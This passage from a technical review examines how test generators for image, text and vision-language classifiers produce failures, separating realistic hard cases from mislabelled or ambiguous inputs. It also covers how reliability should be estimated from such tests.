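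Wang and colleagues also trained the generator to take a difficulty score along with the class name, and a classifier's scores for the resulting images broadly followed the requested difficulty. Hard images of garbage trucks showed crowded scenes, while easy ones had clean backgrounds. Hard images of English springers, a breed of dog, often included people. A crowded scene doesn't make a garbage truck look more like a church, so some of this difficulty probably has little to do with where a person would draw the border between two classes.

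### Harder at first, easier after training

Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026), in *GenSyn10*, found that synthetic images were harder to classify than real ones. They generated 60,000 images of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with three recent text-to-image models, shrank them to CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pixels, and tested 17 classifiers trained on the real CIFAR-10. All 17 did worse on the synthetic images than on the real ones, by 1.8 to 9.1 percentage points, and made 1.4 to 2.7 times as many errors. The classifier that did best on the synthetic images scored 96.86% on them and 98.83% on the real ones.

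The last column below gives the accuracy after further training on 50,000 of the synthetic images. The other 10,000 served as the test set throughout.

| Classifier | Real images | Synthetic images | Synthetic images, after training on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNASNet-1.0 | 81.7% | 74.3% | 92.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.7% | 84.7% | 98.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 94.1% | 85.0% | 98.9% |
| ViT-Base/16 | 95.0% | 92.8% | 99.9% |
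| Swin-Base | 98.8% | 96.9% | 99.8% |

After this training, every classifier did better on synthetic images than it had originally done on real ones. ResNet-50's error rate on synthetic images fell from 15.3% to 1.3%, compared with its original 6.3% on real photographs. The ten classes seem easier to tell apart in synthetic images once a classifier has adapted to their appearance. However, the comparison somewhat favours the synthetic images. Each prompt produced six images, and Khan and colleagues pooled all the images before splitting them into training and test sets, so many test images probably closely resembled training images from the same prompt.

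The initial errors seem to come more from an unfamiliar style than from closeness to a border between classes. Khan and colleagues mention that the synthetic images have smoother textures than real photographs, and only 24% of them fell within the region that real images occupy in a standard feature space. The seven classifiers with weights made for CIFAR-10 itself lost 7.4 to 9.1 points, while nine of the ten first trained on larger image collections lost at most 4.3. Those ten are also mostly bigger or newer, so broader training may not be the only reason. A fifth of the prompts also specified awkward views, blur or partly hidden objects, which would raise the error rate in any style.

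Wrong labels can explain little of it unless they follow a pattern. One classifier reached 99.88% accuracy after the further training, which would be nearly impossible if even 1% of the test labels were wrong at random. But a classifier can learn a consistent mistake. For example, one model generated images of bulls from prompts for bullfrogs, though Khan and colleagues noticed these images and replaced them.

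The three studies conflict less than they seem to. Yamaguchi and Fukuda's diffusion model was trained on the classifier's own training data, and Wang and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on such data. The models behind GenSyn10 were trained on other images. A typical picture from one of those models can look natural to a person and still be unusual for a classifier trained only on tiny CIFAR-10 photographs. So a tester who wants realistic images that aren't too easy to classify may do better with a generator trained on other data, though some of the failures will then reflect the images' style rather than their content.

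### Images made to satisfy a requirement

The generators in these studies drew from whole classes, while *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) targets particular kinds of image. It starts from a written requirement, such as "If the digit is a 7 and is very thick, then the classifier shall label it as 7". It finds training images that meet the condition, fine-tunes the text-to-image model Flux on them, and generates new images from the same description. It does not search for errors, so the failure rate shows how hard the generated images are without selection for errors.

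Most of the generated images passed. On handwritten digits, thick 7s caused the most failures, and about 97% of the images for the other five requirements passed. Three ImageNet classifiers passed 93.7% to 99.5% of tests on birds, insects, snakes and hoofed animals. But the ImageNet tests were lenient, since they accepted any kind of bird as the answer for a bird, so these rates can't be compared with the classifiers' ordinary accuracy of 85% to 87%. The comparison is fairer for digits, where the classifier was wrong on 0.5% of ordinary test images and about 3% of generated ones. The digit requirements described combinations found in less than 1% of the data, such as a 9 that leans far to the left. Realistic images of rare cases can therefore be harder to classify than ordinary real images.

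For the ten cases with a pass rate below 90%, Mozumder and colleagues inspected 30 failures each. They judged all 300 images realistic, but some didn't meet the condition in the requirement. They report false positive rates below 11.5%, measured as a share of all tests, not of failures. For one driving requirement, which applies when the light is green and no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead, the rate is 11.3%, but all 30 inspected failures showed a vehicle that was too close. The driving model was therefore probably right not to accelerate in nearly every failed test. When they retrained the generator on better-chosen images, only one test in 1,000 failed, and that image also didn't meet the condition.

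Some of the genuine failures look more like weaknesses on a subgroup than borderline cases. A glasses-detection classifier missed plainly visible glasses on some faces, and Mozumder and colleagues suspected from the examples that gender contributed.

*ImageNet-D* (2024) instead selects for difficulty. It starts with a large pool of diffusion-generated images that pair each object with varied nuisances, meaning features such as the background that shouldn't affect the label. It keeps only the images that several existing classifiers got wrong. People then confirmed that each image was valid and high-quality and showed a single class. Classifiers not used in the selection also did badly on these images.

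This shows that good classifiers can misclassify clear, realistic synthetic images, and that the errors are not always specific to one network. It does not show how common such images are, because the selection discarded the easy ones. The human check was essential because selecting images that multiple classifiers get wrong collects mislabelled images at least as efficiently as hard ones.

### Telling hard images from mislabelled ones

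Testers would like a program to distinguish hard inputs from mislabeled ones, but obvious measures such as loss can't do it. If a classifier gives the label 9 a confidence of 0.1 for both a hard 9 and a well-written 4 mislabeled as 9, the loss is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3 in both cases.

Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, studied the problem by making images hard on purpose. They worked with Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and gave each class one of five levels of difficulty and one of five levels of label noise. At the highest noise level, the program replaced 40% of the labels with random ones. They raised the difficulty in three separate experiments:

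- They gave harder classes fewer training images, halving the number at each level.
- They kept the photographs in harder classes varied, and filled easier classes with altered copies of a few.
- They shifted the pixels of images in harder classes towards the learned boundary of an accurate classifier, and discarded any image that crossed it.

In each experiment, greater difficulty and more label noise both raised the loss and lowered the classifier's confidence. This is a problem for any study, including Wang and colleagues', that infers closeness to a class boundary from low confidence, because scarce or varied training images also lowered confidence. Moving images towards the boundary changed the loss less than scarcity or variety did, although Forouzesh and Thiran had to keep those shifts small to avoid changing the predicted class.

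One measure rose with label noise but not with difficulty. It is the distance from an image's feature vector to the average feature vector of its assigned class, computed when the classifier first gets 50% of its training images right. Forouzesh and Thiran combined this distance with the share of training rounds in which the classifier had predicted the assigned label. The combination removed wrong labels while keeping most hard images more reliably than the other methods they tried.

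It would probably work less well on generated tests. Random relabelling mostly produces gross mismatches, such as a bridge labelled as a spider, whereas a search that opens the loop of a 9 produces a 4 that may still share features with the 9. The experiment also produced no images near the true boundary between classes. Its third method changed pixels so slightly that a person would still see the same object, and only the image's position relative to one classifier changed.

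Wang and colleagues have indirect evidence that very hard generated images are risky. Adding moderately difficult ones to the training data raised a classifier's accuracy from 93.0% to 94.2%, while adding those with a difficulty of 0.5 or more lowered it to 92.0%. Wrong labels among the hardest images could explain the drop, but so could correctly labelled images that are too odd to learn from. When they generated images from a high difficulty score without the text prompt, the images sometimes did not show the requested class.

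### Between two faces

Poor image quality is the other thing that can pass for difficulty. Rahimi and Marcel (2026), in *ScoreMix*, tried to rule it out for images that blend two people's faces. They trained a diffusion model in which every class is one person. At each denoising step, the model predicts a direction towards person A and another towards person B, and the program follows the average of the two:

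*S*_mix = 0.5 *S*_A + 0.5 *S*_B

They then used cosine distance to measure where the blended faces lay in the feature space of a face recogniser trained only on real photographs. Cosine distance is 0 for two vectors that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles.

| Distance measured | Average |
|---|---|
| From a blended face to the centres of its two source people | 0.687 |
| From a blended face to the 100 nearest other people | 0.775 |
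| Between blended faces of the same pair | 0.466 |
| Between real photographs of the same person | 0.514 |

Rahimi and Marcel conclude that these images are hard because they lie near the border between two people, not because they look bad. The measurements only partly support this. The first distance, 0.687, is an average over both sources, so a face at 0.40 from A and 0.97 from B would give the same result as one midway between them. It is also surprisingly high. If the centres for A and B are at right angles, a point midway between them lies only 0.29 from each, and real photographs that are 0.514 apart lie about 0.30 from their own centre. The blended faces are only slightly closer to their sources than to the nearest strangers, so they resemble a new person more than a borderline picture of A or B.

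The tight grouping of the blended faces isn't evidence of quality either, because a generator that gave every face in a group the same smeared jaw would also produce a tight group. Nobody rated the pictures. A blended face also has no correct name, so a tester can't count any answer as wrong. Rahimi and Marcel treat each pair as a new person when they use the images for training, which suits their purpose but doesn't solve the tester's problem.

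### Images that people disagree about

The true boundary between classes is sometimes a zone in which people give different answers. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) call an input *x* truly ambiguous if *P*(*c* | *x*) > 0 for more than one class *c*, where *P* is the true probability of each class, not a classifier's estimate. A good classifier's boundary should run through this zone. Where it lies outside, the classifier mislabels the images between its boundary and the zone, and these images, which each have one clear label, are the hard boundary samples that a tester wants.

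A zone of this kind lowers the failure rates in the one-dimensional example, where the correct class changes at 0 and the prediction at 0.3. Suppose people disagree about everything between −0.2 and 0.2. Only images between 0.2 and 0.3 are confirmed failures. The rate falls from 4.8% to 1.8% for the varied generator (*s* = 1) and from 0.7% to 0.35% for the more typical one (*s* = 0.5). The varied generator loses a larger share of its failures, so its rate drops from about seven times the other's to about five times. If the prediction changed at 0.1, inside the zone, there would be no confirmed failures.

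Weiss and colleagues also looked at how often a classifier's uncertainty reflects an ambiguous image. From 10,000 handwritten test digits, they took the 300 on which a classifier's output had the highest entropy. They judged only 18 to be potentially ambiguous, and few of those clearly so. Some of the other 282 were unreadable, and some were ordinary digits that the classifier should have recognised with confidence. The selection was subjective, but 18 out of 300 is few enough to show that low confidence is a poor sign of ambiguity. The result also suggests that much of the region near a learned boundary contains images with a definite label.

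Because ambiguous digits are rare, Weiss and colleagues built a generator for them called AmbiGuess. It samples from the latent space of an autoencoder, guided by gradients, and gives each image a probability for each class instead of a single label. It doesn't use the classifier under test, so its images should be ambiguous to an expert and not only to one badly trained network. They used the images to compare 16 supervisors, programs that flag inputs a classifier is likely to get wrong. The supervisors that were best at spotting ambiguous images did worse on unreadable, unfamiliar and adversarial ones, and vice versa. Testers therefore can't assume that a supervisor that catches corrupted images will also catch ambiguous ones.

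In *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity*, Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues instead trained a generative adversarial network to produce images that a given two-class classifier can't decide about, such as a digit that looks like both a 7 and a 1. For each of 15 combinations of classifier and task, they generated 15,000 images and kept only those very close to the classifier's decision boundary. This removed 86% of the images on average. The FID (lower is better) rose by 250 points.

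Part of the rise in FID near the boundary comes from the method, so it is weaker evidence of unrealistic images than it appears. FID compares whole sets, and few real 7s look like 1s, so even a set of natural borderline digits would differ from the real collection. Smaller sets also tend to score worse. A fairer standard would be an equal number of real digits from near the same boundary. The rise is still large enough that many of the images were probably poor, and Gomes and colleagues describe the generator as inefficient near the boundary.

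They then sorted the remaining images into groups with similar features and picked the most central image of each. The groups were only moderately distinct, with silhouette scores between 0.26 and 0.52, where 1 means perfect separation. In the clearest case, 7 against 1, all the chosen images lacked part of the 7's top stroke. Nobody outside the team judged the images. If other people still read them as 7s, the missing stroke points to a real weakness in the classifier, but if they split between 7 and 1, the classifier's uncertainty is justified. Asking people about one central image per group would be an easy first check.

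### What an error on an ambiguous image means

An error on an ambiguous image is not a confirmed failure if some readers would give the same answer. Suppose half of readers see a 4 and half see a 9. A developer who trained the classifier to stop answering 4 would be teaching it to prefer one guess over the other. An answer of 2 would still be a mistake, since no reader would find it plausible. A tester can therefore keep ambiguous images in the test by accepting every label that readers find plausible and counting only other answers as failures.

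Photographs raise the same issue when they show more than one object. In the insect tests of Mozumder and colleagues, 36.3% of the 932 failures they examined were common to all three classifiers, and the most frequent wrong answers were "cardoon" and "daisy", both flowers. One picture showed a moth sitting on a daisy. Both are easy to see, but a classifier that can give only one answer has to omit one of them. Mozumder and colleagues leave it to the developer to decide whether that is a fault.

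Small panels make it easier for ambiguous images to be counted as confirmed failures. Suppose people are evenly split between the intended class and another, and an image is confirmed only if every assessor names the intended class. Two assessors will both do so a quarter of the time, and five will do so about 3% of the time. In the studies that used two crowd workers per image, some confirmed failures may be images that a larger panel would have split on. This would inflate the count most for generators that make many borderline images.

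Ambiguous images are more useful for testing confidence than for testing answers. If readers split evenly between 4 and 9, the ideal output gives each a confidence of 0.5. One way to score an output is

−∑ *P*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

where *P*(*c*) is the share of people who choose class *c* and *p*(*c*) is the classifier's confidence in it. An output of 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.69, the best possible here. An output of 0.99 for 4 and 0.01 for 9 scores 2.31, although 4 is a defensible answer. The score needs enough readers to estimate the shares, and two are far too few.

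Such overconfidence matters when someone acts on the output. Weiss and colleagues give the example of an ultrasound image with too little information to show whether a patient has cancer. A probability that reflects this uncertainty can help the patient decide about further tests, while a confident answer either way could mislead them. More training data of the same kind can't remove the uncertainty, because the information isn't in the image.

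### Matching images by their distance from the border

None of these studies tests the hard-boundary explanation directly. A direct test would compare error rates between images from several generators, matched by distance from the true boundary. Rahimi and Marcel measured distances for only one generator, while Khan and colleagues compared synthetic images with real ones without measuring how close either were to a boundary. The experiment with salvaged seeds showed that seeds starting near the learned boundary quickly lead to misclassifications, but it didn't match them with images from another generator.

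The distance would have to be based on human judgments. Matching on distance to the learned boundary would be circular, since an image on the wrong side of it is by definition a raw failure, so the matched groups would have equal failure rates whatever the cause. The share of readers who choose the intended class is a reasonable substitute, with perhaps ten or twenty readers per image.

Suppose two generators each make 1,000 images. An image is clear if all readers agree on what it shows, and borderline if only a large majority agrees. The classifier's error rates might be as follows.

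| Generator | Clear images | Errors | Borderline images | Errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 900 | 9 (1%) | 100 | 20 (20%) | 29 |
| Less realistic, case 1 | 600 | 6 (1%) | 400 | 80 (20%) | 86 |
| Less realistic, case 2 | 600 | 36 (6%) | 400 | 80 (20%) | 116 |

In the first case, the less realistic generator finds three times as many errors only because it makes more borderline images, as the hard-boundary explanation predicts. In the second, it also causes 30 extra errors on images that nobody finds difficult. Artefacts, an unfamiliar style or a neglected subgroup could cause these errors. Removing a suspicious texture, or retraining the classifier on images in the same style, would help to distinguish these causes. Errors that remained after both changes would be the best candidates for mistakes far from the class boundary.

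## Tests of text classifiers and vision-language models

Text classifiers sort passages into classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. Test generators for these classifiers edit a correctly classified passage, much as those for image classifiers edit a seed image. Researchers usually call these edits attacks, but Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, treat them as software tests. As with images, reported failures can far outnumber real ones.

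### How one word can change the label

A program can make a pixel slightly brighter without anyone noticing, but it can't change a word by a tiny amount. As Huang and colleagues point out, readers can see every edit to a text, and a single edit, such as deleting "not" from "I do not like the movie," can reverse the label.

Near-synonyms are a less obvious danger. Suppose a classifier correctly labels the restaurant review "The service was unhurried" as positive. A generator tries two replacements for "unhurried".

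| Sentence | A person reads | Confidence in "positive" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service was unhurried. | Positive | 0.85 | Seed |
| The service was relaxed. | Positive | 0.45 | Real failure |
| The service was slow. | Negative | 0.06 | False failure |

Changing one word to "relaxed" keeps the compliment, while changing it to "slow" turns it into a complaint about much the same pace. A tool that looks for the lowest confidence in "positive" returns the "slow" version and discards the "relaxed" version, which the classifier actually gets wrong. Neither a limit on the number of changed words nor a grammar check would help, because each version changes only one word and both are grammatical. An image search can take smaller steps to avoid changing the correct label, but a text search can only try other words.

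Many tools compare the embeddings of the old and new words to check that a substitution preserves meaning. However, words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, and opposites often appear in similar contexts. Huang and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.846 between "accept" and "reject" in BERT, a widely used language model, where 1 is the maximum. A synonym can also be wrong in context. One tool changed a question about a phone that was "100% charged" to "100% indicted", though the two words are synonyms only in the legal sense.

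### Tighter limits on meaning and grammar

An early experiment measured what happens to the failure count when a tool has to preserve meaning and grammar. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, started with TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms until the classifier errs. They kept its search procedure and tightened its limits:

- They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, using embeddings designed to keep opposites apart.
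- They required a similarity of at least 0.98 between the embeddings of the original and edited passages.
- They rejected any edit in which a grammar checker found a new error.

Morris and colleagues used human judgements to set both similarity thresholds. For the passage threshold, they generated examples at five settings from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ten ratings for each of 100 examples per setting. People rated how strongly they agreed that the edit preserved the meaning, on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers wanted an average of at least 4.

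The table shows the results for a BERT classifier before and after the change. Attack success is the share of passages for which the tool found a misclassified version.

| Measure | IMDB film reviews | Yelp business reviews | One-sentence film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved (1 to 5) | 3.41 → 4.06 | 3.05 → 3.94 | 3.37 → 4.18 |
| Edits that added grammatical errors | 52.8% → 0% | 61.2% → 0% | 28.3% → 0% |
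| Attack success | 85.0% → 13.9% | 93.2% → 5.3% | 86.6% → 10.6% |

The edited texts also became harder to spot. People's accuracy at judging whether a one-sentence review was real or computer-altered fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

In this experiment, the grammar check accounted for little of the lost attack success, and the limits on changes in meaning accounted for much more. On one-sentence reviews, dropping only the grammar check raised success from 10.6% to 11.6%. Dropping the limit on changes in the passage's meaning raised it to 28.7%, and dropping the limit for individual words raised it to 52.9%.

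Morris and colleagues also found that loose limits had distorted an earlier comparison of tools, in which TextFooler had more successes than GeneticAttack, an older tool that uses a genetic algorithm. When both used the same limits, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler's, at 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict limits and 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose ones. But it needed at least 40 times as many calls to the classifier.

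### How many of the lost failures were real

The judges in that experiment rated meaning and did not rate the label. If the old limits had mostly let through false failures, the tester would have lost few real failures when attack success fell. On one-sentence reviews, the stricter tool could have produced as many confirmed failures as the original only if people confirmed at most about 12% of the original's raw failures.

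A later study suggests that the true share was much higher. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about texts that had fooled a classifier of positive and negative reviews. The texts came from nine tools. For TextFooler, 85.9% of people's labels matched the original, compared with 88.8% for unaltered texts. With only two classes, some matches must have been lucky guesses. If everyone who couldn't tell the class guessed at random, about 72% of the answers came from people who recognized the original class.

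At that rate, the original TextFooler would have produced confirmed failures for about 62% of the one-sentence reviews, and the stricter version for at most 10.6%. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different classifiers and samples, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the failures that the strict limits removed were real.

This is probably because an edit can change the meaning without changing the label. Huang and colleagues give the example of an edit that has a reviewer watch a nice film at the cinema instead of at home, which changes the facts but leaves the review positive. A limit on how much the meaning can change excludes such edits as well as those that reverse the label. The low success rates also apply only to word substitutions, since Morris and colleagues did not test whether paraphrasing whole sentences would find more failures.

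### Natural wording with the wrong label

*Elephant in the Room* (2020) had already reported that most attack methods fooled the classifier but often produced unnatural language and did not properly preserve the label. The larger survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues shows that unnatural language and label changes don't always occur together. The table covers five of the nine tools.

| Tool | Labels that matched the original | Texts that people thought a computer had altered |
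|---|---|---|
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% |

Of the nine tools, FGA produced the texts that people found least suspicious, followed by BAE and CLARE. But people labelled the BAE and CLARE texts with accuracy little better than chance. Both tools use a language model to suggest words that fit the surrounding text. "Great" and "awful" both fit in "The food was ___", so a substitution can easily keep a sentence fluent while reversing its correct label.

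FGA did well on both measures, which shows that generated texts can have both natural wording and correct labels. It may have had an advantage in naturalness because it could change at most 20% of the words, while Dyrmishi and colleagues allowed most tools up to 40%. In the survey, texts with more changed words seemed less natural, but the number of changes had no detectable effect on whether people chose the original label, which even one badly chosen word can reverse. The survey covered only short English reviews, so the pattern may differ for other kinds of text.

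Huang and colleagues checked labels on a wider range of tasks, including whether one sentence follows from another and whether two questions mean the same thing. Four tools made 8,000 tests and reported 3,262 failures. The researchers showed 500 of these failures to three workers each. In 44% of cases, most workers chose a label other than the inherited one, which made the failure a false alarm. That implies roughly 1,827 real failures. The paper gives 1,435, but this is 44% of 3,262, which is the estimated number of false alarms.

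Only 15% of the checked failures both read naturally and preserved the original meaning. About 56% of the checked failures were real, so a tester who required both qualities would keep at most about a quarter of the real ones.

Huang and colleagues built AEON to filter out bad tests. It compares both the whole passage and the few words around each edit before and after the change, because comparing only whole passages can miss one altered word. It also hides each word in turn and calculates the probability that a language model assigns to it. Selecting tests with AEON lowered the false alarm rate from 44% to 26.2%. But filtering failures that a tool has already found can only raise the share that are real, and any real failures that the filter rejects are lost.

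### Recent checks on text tests

False failures remain common in newer work. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) tested language models with rules about how editing an input should affect the output, such as that a harmless rewording should not change the answer. The researchers inspected 967 reported violations by hand and judged 62% of them real faults. The most common cause of false reports was an edit that had not changed the input as intended.

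The gap can be much wider for classifiers that screen harmful content. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, report an attack success rate above 99% and high automatic similarity scores. In a human check of a sample of the edited texts, only 7% kept their original meaning, 63% changed meaning and 30% were nonsensical. The sample came from one fact-checking dataset, and almost all of it targeted a classifier trained to resist attacks, which may have required heavier edits. The reviewers judged whether the meaning had changed, not whether the correct label had, so more than 7% of the failures could be real. But if an edit makes a false claim true, the classifier is right to let it through.

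Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, put a filter between raw and verified failures. They choose which words to edit by estimating how much each one influences the classifier, as XMutant does with the strokes of a digit. An edited text *x*′ has to pass two tests against the original *x*:

min(*P*(*x* implies *x*′), *P*(*x*′ implies *x*)) > τ₁

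*L*(*x*′) − *L*(*x*) ≤ τ₂

*P* is a language model's estimate of how likely one text is to follow from the other. Testing both directions catches lost as well as added information. *L* is a language model's loss, which is higher for awkward wording. Subtracting the original's loss avoids penalising an edit for awkwardness in the original. The τ values are thresholds.

Guided editing produced 2.30 times as many verified failures as the simpler methods that Chen and Besenk compared it with. An automatic filter determined which failures counted, though human annotators mostly agreed that the accepted texts had kept their labels. One of the paper's illustrations shows a possible weakness in the filter. The edit changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", which many readers would call negative, but the implication score is still 0.65.

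### VLTest: filtering before the test

Vision-language models add a difficulty, because the right answer depends on how the picture and text relate. Duan and colleagues designed VLTest to edit the picture, the text or both. For pictures, it uses a generative model to encode the image as a 32 by 32 grid of codes, then replaces the most common codes with others. For text, it paraphrases a sentence, swaps some of the words and keeps the versions closest to the original.

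VLTest filters these variants before testing the model on them. A text variant must imply the original and be implied by it, each with a probability of at least 0.80. An altered picture must have an embedding similarity of at least 0.90 to the original. For some tasks, VLTest also checks how well the picture and text match. If a caption fitted its picture before the change, for example, the match score must stay at or above 95% of its original value. VLTest skips this check for question answering, because the score doesn't show whether the answer has changed.

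The table shows how well the text and image filters worked, according to the vision-language model that acts as judge.

| Measure | Text variants | Image variants |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the expected answer before filtering | 78.8% | 86.5% |
| Passed the filter | 70.8% | 82.7% |
| Kept the expected answer, among those that passed | 93.1% | 95.4% |
| Good variants that the filter rejected | 16.4% | 8.8% |

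Wrong labels were more common among the reported failures than among the filtered variants. The judge confirmed 86.3% to 91.6% of failures from image-only changes, 77.0% to 86.8% from text-only changes and 75.0% to 83.0% from joint changes, depending on the task and model. Only about 7% of the filtered text variants had lost the expected answer, but 13% to 23% of the text-only failures went unconfirmed. Collecting only the cases where the output changes raises the share of wrong labels, as it does for image classifiers. Text-only failures were least reliable when the model had to judge a statement about two pictures, because such statements often depend on a number or a word such as "all".

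Two edits that each preserve the expected answer can also change it when combined. For example, a picture of a dark orange ball might be paired with the text "The ball is orange". Making the ball paler or changing the text to "The ball is dark orange" keeps the statement true, but doing both makes it false. In 8.3% of the reported joint failures, the expected answer had changed even though each edit alone preserved it.

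Filtering increased the number of confirmed failures as well as their share. Duan and colleagues switched the filters off in three of their task and model combinations and kept the same number of calls to the model under test. These are the averages:

| Setting | Share of reported failures confirmed | Confirmed failures from one kind of edit, per 1,000 calls | Confirmed failures that needed both edits, per 1,000 calls |
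|---|---|---|---|
| No filters | 71.8% | 46.2 | 108.7 |
| All filters | 81.6% | 55.1 | 145.9 |

For the last column, the judge also had to confirm that the model handled each edit correctly when it was made alone. In one such failure, a model answered "brown" for the color of some doughnuts in the original picture. It gave the same answer after a slight change to their shading and after a rewording of the question, but answered "yellow" after both changes together.

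The limits imposed by Morris and colleagues had the opposite effect on the number of failures found, probably because of how each tool uses its budget. TextFooler has few synonyms to choose from for any passage, and its search fails when none of them passes the limits. VLTest has thousands of text variants per seed and can reject one before the test without calling the model. Its filters also keep most of the good variants. Stricter checks are therefore less likely to reduce the number of real failures found when a tool has plenty of replacements and uses its budget mainly for model calls.

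With the same filters and budget, VLTest's image edits produced 1.8 to 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a version of Sinvad, and its text edits produced 2.3 to 2.5 times as many as TextFooler. VLTest also found failures for more of the seeds, so its advantage did not come only from repeated failures on a few easy seeds.

### Smaller changes to both inputs

Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026), in *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, measured both failures and the size of the edits that caused them. They asked four models to draw a box around a named object. They then searched for edits to the picture, the prompt or both that reduced the overlap between the predicted and correct boxes (the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover) while staying small. Picture edits were effects such as blur or fog, and prompt edits were misspellings,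 synonyms or irrelevant text. Each search started from an overlap of at least 0.5, and an overlap below 0.25 counted as a failure.

The results for Qwen3-VL on photographs of a single object include image similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures, and text change, which is 0 for identical prompts.

| What the search could change | Failures | Image similarity | Text change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 4.2% | 0.906 | – |
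| Prompt only | 43.2% | – | 0.352 |
| Both | 52.6% | 0.958 | 0.224 |

The joint search made smaller changes to each input without finding fewer failures. More broadly, joint tests used significantly smaller text edits than text-only tests in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and type of scene, and they were never significantly less successful by this measure of failure. But a small edit isn't necessarily realistic. Few users would type an invisible character, even though it barely changes the prompt. Replacing "elephant" with "pachyderm" changes many letters and still reads naturally.

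Some failures in this study don't depend on the label. Kimi-VL often returned text in the wrong format. On pictures with several kinds of object, its failure rate under joint changes rose from 16% to 92% when Weissl and colleagues counted malformed answers as failures. A malformed answer is wrong wherever the object is, so a tester needs to check only that the prompt and picture are still understandable.

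People made 2,976 assessments of the altered inputs, but these covered only 144 different tests. They found the input clear enough to do the task in 60.2% to 75.9% of assessments, depending on which model the test targeted. When they accepted a task, their boxes had an average overlap of 0.47 to 0.54 with the correct ones, compared with 0.01 to 0.24 for the models. People still did better than every model when rejected tasks counted as zero overlap.

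Many of these failures are therefore probably real, though people often disagreed about which inputs were clear. Their agreement score was only 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-VL, which failed mostly on altered prompts, people rejected 21.6% of tasks because the prompt was unclear and 11.5% because the picture was unclear. The published acceptance rates combine picture, prompt and joint changes, so it is unknown whether the smaller joint edits were also easier to understand.

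## Whether realistic failures are more useful

A confirmed failure may be of little use to the person who finds it, depending on the purpose of the test. A tester who wants to estimate how often a classifier will err in use needs inputs in the proportions that users supply them. A tester who wants to find a defect can use any input that exposes it. A developer who plans to retrain the model wants examples that improve its answers to other inputs, and a defender wants the inputs that an attacker might send.

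### Failures that users almost never meet

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares two ways of testing ordinary software. In operational testing, the tester draws inputs at random from the operational profile, which is how often each input is expected in use. In debug testing, the tester picks inputs that seem likely to fail, as search-based generators do.

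They divide a program's failing inputs into failure regions, each of which one fix would repair. Region *i* has a failure rate *q*ᵢ, the probability that a user's input falls in it, and a detection rate *d*ᵢ, the probability that a debug test does. If the developer repairs every region that the tests reveal, the expected probability of failure after *T* tests is

∑ *q*ᵢ(1 − *d*ᵢ)ᵀ for debug testing, and ∑ *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ)ᵀ for operational testing

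Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits has two failure regions. It misreads 7s with a crossbar, which make up 1% of users' digits, and digits drawn in outline, which make up one in 100,000. A generator produces outlined digits in 20% of its tests and crossed 7s in 0.1%. In 200 tests, it would produce about 40 outlined digits and probably no crossed 7s.

| | Generator | Inputs drawn as in use |
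|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 40 | 2 |
| Chance of revealing the crossed 7s | 18% | 87% |
| Chance of revealing the outlined digits | almost 100% | 0.2% |
| Expected errors per million uses after repair | 8,186 | 1,350 |

Before testing, the classifier made 10,010 errors per million uses. The generator finds 20 times as many failures but leaves six times as many errors, because fixing the failures on outlined digits prevents only 10 errors per million uses. People could read all of these images and would agree with their labels, so checking the failures would not reveal the problem. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare".

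The generator would do better than operational testing if it produced crossed 7s more often than users do. If its detection rate for that region were 2%, it would leave only about 176 errors per million.

Good guesses about where failures lie may still not make a program reliable enough. In one of Frankl and colleagues' examples, a program has one large failure region, with a failure rate of 1%, and five small ones, each with a rate of 0.1%. The tester can run six tests and wants to reduce the total failure rate from 1.5% to 1%. A debug tester who aims one test at each region, and hits each small one half the time, finds at least one failure 97% of the time but reaches the target only 4.1% of the time. Operational testing finds at least one failure only 9% of the time but reaches the target 5.8% of the time.

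Which method works better can also depend on the number of tests. In another example, debug testing gives the more reliable program after 400 tests, but operational testing gives the more reliable one after about 1,318. When failures are extremely rare in use, operational testing has almost no chance of finding them, and only debug testing offers some hope of improvement.

Two assumptions limit how far these results apply to classifiers. The formulas weight failures only by frequency, although a rare error can be far more harmful than a common one. Frankl and colleagues suggest analysing each level of severity separately. The formulas also assume that a fix removes a whole failure region and causes no new failures, but developers usually repair a neural network by retraining it, which can change its output on any input.

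### Estimating reliability in use

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) sets out how many random test cases a tester must run before trusting an AI system. The system passes if its observed failure rate is below the permitted rate *p*₀ by at least a margin *d*. If the number of failures roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the test needs about *z*²*p*₀/*d*² cases, where *z* is 1.645 for 95% confidence. For a permitted rate of 0.1% and a margin of 0.05 percentage points, that is about 10,800 cases. Counting the failures a generator finds can't replace this random testing, because that count has no fixed relation to how often users meet the failures.

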